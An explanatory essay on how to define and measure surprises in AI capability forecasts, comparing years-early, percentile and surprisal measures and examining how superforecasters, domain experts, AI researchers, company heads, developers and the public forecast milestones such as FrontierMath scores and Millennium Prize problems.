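# Counting AI capability surprises: baselines, observers and hindsight bias

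## What a capability surprise is and how its size is measured

A capability surprise is a gap between what an observer expected an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be able to do by a certain date and what it could do on that date. The surprise is upward if the system could do more than the observer expected and downward if it could do less. People have made dated forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and they still disagree about whether it more often exceeds expectations or falls short of them, with both sides able to cite cases.

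Todd (2026) gives a recent example of an upward surprise in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd estimated that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) made up of extremely hard mathematics problems. Most of the panel expected a lower score. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

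The downward cases go back further. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, opens with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39 years to come true. In *The AI Illusion*, the speech researcher Pieraccini (2026) recalls colleagues in the 1990s who thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was "a few years away" and kept thinking so for decades. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus wrote that human-level general AI had not arrived in 2025 and that AI agents had proved unreliable, and he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes one agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu.

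Lists like these cannot settle the matter, because a list of only failed predictions will contain only downward surprises, whatever the full record looks like, and 18 months is a short part of a long history. Some of the disappointment is also about adoption or profits rather than capability. *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that when Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", he was talking about how slowly people and firms change their habits. The complaint in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) is mostly about profits. Both may be right even if a system can do more than anyone forecast.

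### The four parts of a testable claim

A claim of surprise needs an observer, an expectation the observer held beforehand, a dated result, and a rule for comparing the result with the expectation. In the FrontierMath case, Todd's central estimate for the best score by the end of 2026 was 32%, and the best score had reached 94% by September. Subtracting his estimate from that score gives a surprise of 62 points, with three months of the forecast period remaining.

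Whether AI beat expectations depends on whose expectations are meant. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected that figure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had expected six hours, which still looked about right in October. The same measurements were therefore an upward surprise for most of the panel but, so far, not for Todd.

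Identifying a surprise requires knowing what people expected beforehand, not just how they reacted. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) notes that journalists called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "dazzling", but those words do not show what the journalists would have predicted a year earlier. To find out whether experts had really been surprised, Ajeya had to use contests and surveys in which people had recorded their forecasts.

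Comparing a prediction with what happened requires a date for each. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably automate any mental task needing less than a second of thought "either now or in the near future". The archive lists the prediction as falsified in 2021, but Ng named no year. The compilers chose that date, and if they had chosen 2030, the entry would still be open.

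The choice of baseline is a problem in its own right, because it can determine whether a result counts as a large surprise or almost none. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast (the middle answer) for FrontierMath was 40%. The result was 40.7%, which was almost no surprise against the median. But the score had risen about twentyfold from the survey's 2% starting point, so someone who expected no change would report a much larger surprise than someone who trusted the median.

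### Astonishment, and surprise about the present

In ordinary speech, surprise is a feeling. *Novelty or Surprise?*, a paper on how the two concepts differ, distinguishes this feeling from its cause, a mismatch between an expectation and an observation. Only the mismatch can be counted, and the feeling is a rather poor measure of it.

Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people to guess the weights of strangers from photographs and to state how likely each guess was to fall within ten pounds of the truth. Their average confidence was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. When people were wrong, those who had been more confident reported more surprise, as one would hope. In a further experiment, participants also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The width of the range made almost no difference to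 how surprised they felt, although a narrow range is a confident forecast and missing it should be more surprising. Feeling surprised also did not make them less confident in the next round.

A researcher who says "I was stunned by this model" gives some evidence of having expected less, but very little evidence of how much less, or of what probability they would have given the result beforehand. People can also be stunned without having made a forecast.

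People can also be surprised by what systems can already do, and this error about the present is easy to mistake for an error about the pace of progress. A likely example comes from MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. The best published score had been about 7%, and forecasters in 2021 expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022. The result was 50%. Ajeya points out in a footnote that the paper announcing the 50% also mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If that result already existed when the forecasters answered, a system had passed their prediction for the following year before they made it. Part of their error would then come from not knowing about that result. A simple safeguard is to ask every forecaster for the current best score as well as the future one.

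### Three measures of size

A hypothetical forecaster predicts the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Her median is 40% and her 80% interval is 25% to 60%, meaning she sees a 10% chance of a score below that range and a 10% chance of one above it. The actual score is 65%.

The obvious measure is the distance, 25 points, but it has two problems. First, the same number of points can be a larger or smaller step depending on where it falls on the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, which Todd admits to missing in early forecasts. Second, the distance doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. Three other measures avoid one or both problems.

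*Years early or late.* Suppose her medians for the next two years were 53% and 65%. The score she expected in two years has already been reached, so it is two years early. Todd's statement that FrontierMath ran "more than three years early" uses the same reasoning, since Todd's own forecast did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. The measure is easy to understand and allows comparison between benchmarks with different scales. However, it needs forecasts for more than one date and still doesn't account for how sure the forecaster was.

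*The percentile of the result* is the share of her probability that lay below what happened. Her interval alone shows only that 65% is above her 90th percentile. If she also said beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a score of 65% or more, the result is at her 95th percentile. A result near the 50th percentile is about what she expected, a high percentile is an upward surprise, and a low one is a downward surprise. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who forecast two benchmarks in 2022, later reported results at his 41st and 66th percentiles, according to Ajeya. Neither result was much of a surprise.

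The *surprisal* of an outcome is −log₂(p), measured in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it beforehand. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and every further halving adds another. A 5% event carries 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row from a fair coin. The measure works for yes-or-no questions, where a distance in points makes no sense. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that in 2022 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions, had given this a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. The surprisal was therefore 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists.

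The three measures can disagree about which of two surprises is larger. The table compares the benchmark forecast with two more invented ones. In the first, the forecaster thinks a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen is twelve years away and gives it a 20% chance of arriving within four years. It arrives after exactly four. In the second, the forecaster thinks a new training method will either work or fail. She gives a 48% chance to a score below 30%, 48% to a score above 70%, and 4% to anything in between, with her median at 50%. The score turns out to be 50%.

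| Invented case | Years early | Percentile | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of 65% | 2 | 95th | 4.3 bits |
| Kitchen robot after four years | 8 | 80th | 2.3 bits |
| Training method that half works | 0 | 50th | 4.6 bits |

A different case ranks highest in each column. The robot came eight years early but is not very surprising, because the forecaster had said she was unsure about the date. The half-working method matched her median exactly, but she had thought that result almost impossible. It is a large surprise that is neither upward nor downward, so a tally of upward and downward surprises would miss it.

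Similar disagreements are familiar in brain research. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. All 18 depend on what the observer believed beforehand, but they use different parts of that belief. Some compare the outcome with a single best guess, as years early does, while surprisal uses only the probability of the outcome. The paper calls two measures indistinguishable if one always rises with the other, so that both rank any set of surprises in the same order. Percentile and surprisal meet that test for upward results if the event is always "a score at least this high". They fail it when the event is a band in the middle, as with the training method. If the question in that case had been whether the score would reach 50%, the surprisal would have been 1 bit.

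Surprisal depends on how the question describes the event. If a scale is divided finely enough, every outcome becomes improbable. For example, a forecaster who spreads her belief evenly over a hundred possible scores will register 6.6 bits whatever the result. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects more generally that surprisal uses "unlikely" as a proxy for "unexpected". The practical answer when scoring forecasts is to fix the wording of the event before the result is known.

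### Why a perfect forecaster is still surprised

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. Of the events she gives a 70% chance, about seven in ten happen and three in ten don't, so she can be calibrated without knowing which ones will happen.

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 independent questions, on average 16 results will fall inside her intervals, two above and two below. But the counts vary by chance. She has an 88% chance of at least one result above her interval, a 13% chance of four or more, about a 4% chance of five or more, and about a 1% chance of six or more. An article listing her two or three upward misses would be accurate but would prove nothing about her judgment. Someone else could use her downward misses to write an article suggesting the opposite.

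*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of forecasting research, describes the standard check of a forecaster's whole record, which is a histogram of the percentiles at which the results fell. For a calibrated forecaster it should be flat, with as many results between the 0th and 10th percentiles as between the 50th and 60th. If the results pile up at the high end, she has been underestimating. If they pile up at both ends, her intervals are too narrow, which means she has been overconfident but not consistently too high or too low.

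Overconfidence of that kind can be severe. In a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), people gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but only about a third of the values fell inside. People aren't always overconfident, though. When Moore and Schatz asked participants for the same kind of range, about two-thirds of the answers fell inside, so those ranges were too wide. Before treating a string of surprises as evidence about AI, it makes sense to check whether the forecaster's ranges were well calibrated on other subjects.

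The calibrated forecaster should collect about 18 bits of surprisal over her 20 questions, since an outcome inside an 80% interval carries 0.3 bits and one above or below it carries 3.3. A total well over 18 bits would show that something is wrong with her forecasts but not which way they lean, because seven misses above the range add up to as many bits as seven split between the two sides. Averaging surprisal over many questions gives the logarithmic score, which *Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) describes as one of the two most popular scoring rules in atmospheric science.

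Finding the direction of a forecaster's errors requires counting the outcomes above and below her range separately. Even a lopsided count is only a reason to suspect bias, because the percentages above assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. In the extreme case, where all 20 answers depend on how good the next model is, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a one-in-ten chance that all of them will be above her range.

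## Surprise relative to whom: researchers, forecasters, developers and the public

The same result can surprise one group and not another. The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 almost exactly matched the typical forecast in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, but it was already higher than Todd and most of his panel expected it to be at the end of 2026.

The forecasters in the survey already expected rapid AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, and anyone who believes that will expect high benchmark scores before then. Their forecasts for the 2025 benchmarks were about right overall, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public's mind.

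### Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared groups more carefully in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months. The organisers wanted participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve others' forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

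By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI: the scores on MATH, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The table adds each probability's surprisal in bits.

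| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| All four | 9.7% on average (15.0 bits in total) | 24.6% on average (9.0 bits in total) |

The superforecasters were more surprised than the domain experts by all four results. For the experts, the QuALITY result was hardly more surprising than a coin landing heads. The six-bit difference between the totals means the experts gave the four results together about 65 times the probability the superforecasters did. That calculation treats the four questions as independent, which they weren't, so the totals exaggerate how surprised either group should have been by the whole set. Within each row, the experts' probability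 was between two and four times as high, and that comparison doesn't depend on independence.

Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, against an actual 0.01 million. The experts' more accurate AI forecasts therefore may not show that they knew more about AI. Optimism about their own subject would explain the results in both fields, although six questions are far too few to show that it does.

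Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So who counts as "the forecasters" mattered little over the whole tournament but a good deal on the AI questions, where a critic could quote either 2.3% or 8.6% as the forecast probability of the same gold medal.

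### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025, the institute has been asking several groups about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the panel's first three rounds, covers 339 experts. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

In those early rounds, the public usually expected the least progress. Its median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of comparisons, implied less progress in 26% and implied more in 4%. In one of the cases where superforecasters expected more, they predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts predicted 25% and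 the public 15%.

A group's median also hides a lot of disagreement inside the group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. A headline saying that "experts" failed to see something coming may therefore describe the median expert even though a quarter of the panel expected it.

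By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected at least one AI milestone sooner than experts did, a change from the usual order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of 20 April to 11 May, which asked when an AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

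Respondents in the same round forecast how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away, but not the experts' or superforecasters'.

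Superforecasters revised their views more than experts or the public did. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked people to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half in nine months. Superforecasters may have learned from their poor results in the 2022 tournament, which were published between the two surveys, but that is a guess. The claim that superforecasters underestimate AI is based on their earlier forecasts, and applying it to their 2026 forecasts would require new evidence.

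Todd's review provides some of that evidence for forecasts made in 2025. Todd predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI systems reached 53% a year before the deadline. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. This ranking matches the one from the 2022 tournament, but it is based on few questions, and Todd scored some of them before their deadlines, which makes upward surprises easier to find. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell inside his stated range, and the other two were far too low.

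### Researchers and the unsolved problems of mathematics

The most extreme gap in Todd's review is for AI researchers. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054.

It took less than two years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium Prize list (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). On 6 October the company released hundreds of further results, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count (2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026, *Quantifying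 the mathocalypse*) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Measured from September, the researchers' forecast was about 28 years too late.

A gap that large is a reason to check the question's wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team has used almost identical questions in every edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 wording. Researchers estimated when it would be "feasible" for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", with a Millennium Prize problem as an example. A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to.

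That definition makes the forecast error slightly larger. A company that solved such a problem in September 2026 must have been able to do it in less than a year from about September 2025. If the 2024 edition kept the same definition, the task became feasible within about nine months of the survey. A less famous result could have met the question's criteria even earlier, since a Millennium problem was only an example.

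The averaging method is another reason for caution. For each task in 2023, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than the middle researcher's answer. Sceptics can push that year back a long way. If four in ten respondents thought a result practically impossible this century, the average would not reach 50% until the other six in ten were 83% sure it had happened. If the team used the same method in 2024, a good many researchers may have expected the result well before 2054. The date alone also doesn't show what probability researchers gave to 2026, so the surprise can be measured in years but not in bits.

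Others were forecasting similar events at around the same time, including a small crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required that an AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof.

| Observer | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solving long-standing problems becomes feasible | 50% by about 2054 |
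| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | AI alone solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% |
| Todd | AI solves such a problem by December 2027 | 7% |

The Metaculus crowd was forecasting something harder than the researchers were, yet its median date was almost 19 years earlier. It also gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. If a journal publishes an independent AI solution by then, the crowd's surprisal will be 1.9 bits, about the same as for two coins both landing heads. Todd's 7% gives 3.8 bits. LEAP's 60% doesn't convert into a surprisal for 2026, because it was the experts' probability that the event would happen at any point in the following 15 years.

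Seventeen amateur and semi-professional forecasters had considered the achievement somewhat unlikely but well within the range of outcomes they allowed for, although it came 28 years earlier than AI researchers had forecast. A group this small is weak evidence for any general claim about who forecasts better, but its forecasts do show that some people could have foreseen the event in 2024.

The survey respondents specialised in AI rather than mathematics, so mathematicians are a separate set of observers. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting mathematicians' first responses two days after the October release. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his used in two very different solutions. These are memories and feelings recorded after the event, without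 dates or probabilities. Mathematicians' actions beforehand are perhaps better evidence of what they expected. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in each of five cities in May 2026 to write problems harder than the existing FrontierMath tiers, so they probably did not expect the existing problems to last.

### Heads of AI companies

Todd found that one group, the heads of AI companies, mostly erred in the other direction, by being slightly too optimistic. It would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict the advances in mathematics. Many dismissed his forecast, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

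Whether "only a little" is fair depends on the measure. A delay of up to a year is short in the history of a technology, but it can triple a six-month wait. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. If a company head says five years, the wait might be as long as six years (adding up to twelve months) or fifteen (multiplying by up to three), and 18 months of data aren't enough to show which is right.

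The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, gives a less favourable score. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal was correct. Three of the four misses came from company heads. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted AI that writes 90% of code, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

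Both results can be correct. If every promise for six months came true in month nine, a reader who used Todd's rule would be satisfied, while the Ledger would record only misses. Five predictions chosen for being high-profile are also a weak sample, and several are vague enough for people to dispute the verdict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) provides a comparison on the other side, noting that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fall far short of what company leaders were warning of. Over Todd's 18 months, events mostly fell between the experts' forecasts and the leaders', closer to the leaders'.

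### What developers see first

AI companies test their models before releasing them, and some models they never release. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that the published FrontierMath scores cover only public models, while each company has others that outsiders cannot use. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from such internal models.

Developers see their own results before the public does, and this advantage can be mistaken for foresight. Suppose a company's new model scores 60% on a benchmark in June, and the company keeps the result private until September. In July, an outsider gives a 10% chance that any system will reach 60% by the end of the year, so her surprisal in September is 3.3 bits. An employee who also made a forecast in July has almost none, because she had already seen the June result. To find out whether the company's staff understood AI progress better than outsiders did,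 one would need the forecasts they made before June.

Working in the industry seems to make little difference by itself. When LEAP's organisers compared industry professionals, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists with one another, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not much above the 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents in LEAP's first three rounds worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and not everyone at a leading company sees its unreleased models. A real advantage among a few people could therefore easily fail to show up in the group's average.

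METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at what a developer knows. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

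Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, someone who had extended the old trend from October 2025 would be about eleven months behind Anthropic's actual progress after twelve months. The size of that error is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which would make the error about five months, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

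The public knew less than Anthropic did, and Anthropic was unsure. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

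Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. The assessment shows that developers hold information the public lacks. But it measures how fast the models improved, not what Anthropic's staff had expected, so it leaves open whether the speed-up surprised them too.

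Some experts underestimate even what existing AI systems can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biosecurity, experts predicted that AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving in about 2030. An AI system had already done so by the time the institute published the study. The experts knew a lot about biological risk, but that didn't mean they knew what AI systems could do. Forecasters may have made a similar error on MATH in 2021 by missing a result that already existed.

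### Should only the best-informed observer count?

One could count only the surprise of the best-informed observers. If a company already has a system that can do something, the public's surprise on release day results from secrecy and doesn't show whether AI progress is hard to predict. To judge that, it makes sense to look at the forecast of whoever had the most relevant information and used it well.

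That person is hard to identify in advance. In 2022 a sensible judge might have picked superforecasters for their proven records, but they were more surprised than domain experts on all four AI questions. After seeing those results, the judge might switch to domain experts. But superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts do on eight-hour tasks in 2026, and nobody knows yet which group is right.

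Picking the observer after the result is known is worse, because someone nearly always turns out to have been right. Suppose twenty forecasters have no special insight, and the result is equally likely to fall at any percentile of each one's forecast, independently of the others. There is an 88% chance that it falls between the 45th and 55th percentiles for at least one of them. If that person is then treated as "the best-informed observer", almost no result will count as a surprise. Developers have the strongest claim to be the best informed, but their evidence is often confidential, and they have commercial reasons to sound more or less confident than they are.

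Even if we could always identify the best-informed observer, that observer's forecast would not answer every question about surprise. Governments act on their own expectations. A ministry that shared the public's median forecast of 2037 for eight-hour tasks would think it had nine more years to prepare than one that shared the superforecasters' 2028. A biosecurity rule timed for a capability expected in 2030 comes years too late if the capability exists in 2025, even if a few testers knew better at the time. Judging how well prepared a society was therefore requires knowing what its decision-makers and their advisers expected.

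This is a good reason to keep counting the surprises of less-informed groups, but those surprises still aren't evidence about how predictable AI is. A government relying on the researchers' forecast of 2054 would have been badly unprepared for the autumn of 2026. But that forecast doesn't show that the proofs were unpredictable, because a few forecasters on Metaculus had given more than a 25% chance to a date before 2030.

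Ministers and legislators rarely publish dated probabilities, so anyone studying their expectations has to use a substitute. The policy specialists on LEAP are probably the closest one available, and their forecasts did not differ systematically from those of the panel's other experts. An official who took their advice in the spring of 2026 would probably have planned for roughly an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030, which was two years later than the superforecasters' date and seven years earlier than the voters'.

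## Whether survey answers are real expectations

In a survey, AI researchers predicted that some famous mathematics problems would stay unsolved until about 2054, but some of them may never have considered the question before. If someone makes up a number on the spot, events can prove it wrong without contradicting anything the person really expected.

Political pollsters know the problem well. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on AI forecasting, Alexander recalls a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. Presumably few respondents thought these were different groups. People without a settled view formed one while answering, and the wording influenced it.

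A made-up answer can still reflect a vague belief. A researcher who types "20 years" may mean only that human-level AI is neither close nor impossible. She would be wrong if it arrived next month but not if it arrived in 15 or 30 years, which a literal count would record as misses of five and ten years. So it matters how vague the belief is, and the surveys of machine-learning researchers offer several ways to check.

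### How the surveys worked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to every author at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions with a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. The third survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), covered authors at six venues.

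| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Even chance that AI can do all human tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that AI can do all human occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

For each milestone, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of reaching it to rise to 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. No respondent answered every question. As few as 24 people considered a given milestone in 2016, and about 250 did in 2023. The whole survey took about 12 minutes in 2016 and 16 in 2023.

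About four in five researchers didn't reply, so those who did may be unusual. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. But Grace and colleagues doubt that enthusiasts dominated the sample, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. This makes bias less of a concern but raises doubts about how much thought went into the answers. In 2016, a third of respondents had given the question little or very little thought.

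### Two wordings, 77 years apart

The last two rows of the table contain the first warning sign. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

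Different people answered the two questions, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But the team assigned the questions at random, so both groups should have held similar beliefs on average. The occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that this "massively changes" the forecasts. Thinking about surgeons may have reminded people of real obstacles, which would make the later date the more considered one, or it may just have put them in a cautious mood.

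Even whether a question fixed the years or the probabilities made a large difference to the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw 2023 answers about when AI could do all human tasks. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable".

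If AI became able to do all human work in 2100, that would be a downward surprise measured against the 2016 answers about tasks (39 years late) but an upward surprise measured against the answers about occupations (38 years early). Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski found seven recent articles that cited either 2023 figure, and six gave only the one for tasks.

Some of these errors are systematic and would bias a count of surprises. The fixed-years form produced later dates than the other form in all three surveys, so a count based on it would include more upward surprises. Errors that varied at random from one question to the next would add large surprises in both directions, without favouring either. The method of summarising the answers matters too. Alexander takes the 2016 forecast for a good high-school history essay to be 2023, which is also when he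 thinks AI managed it. Grace and colleagues, who averaged fitted curves from both forms, reported 2026, which by Alexander's date would make the same respondents three years too late instead of exactly right.

### Answers at a fixed distance

Platt's law, which Alexander attributes to Charles Platt, is the half-serious observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. A forecast that far out is still interesting, but nobody will hold the forecaster to it. If people choose a comfortable number of years instead of estimating a date, their predicted dates should get one year later with every year that passes.

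Alexander tested this on the 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over those six years, the median change in the forecast date was three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. The mean change was only about one year later, because three forecasts moved much earlier, including two about mathematics that moved by 24 and 29 years.

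A forecaster can move a date back without making a mistake. If a breakthrough has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, it has an even chance of arriving within ten years, and that is still true after six years without one. A forecaster who sincerely believed this would give the same answers as someone who repeated "ten years" out of habit.

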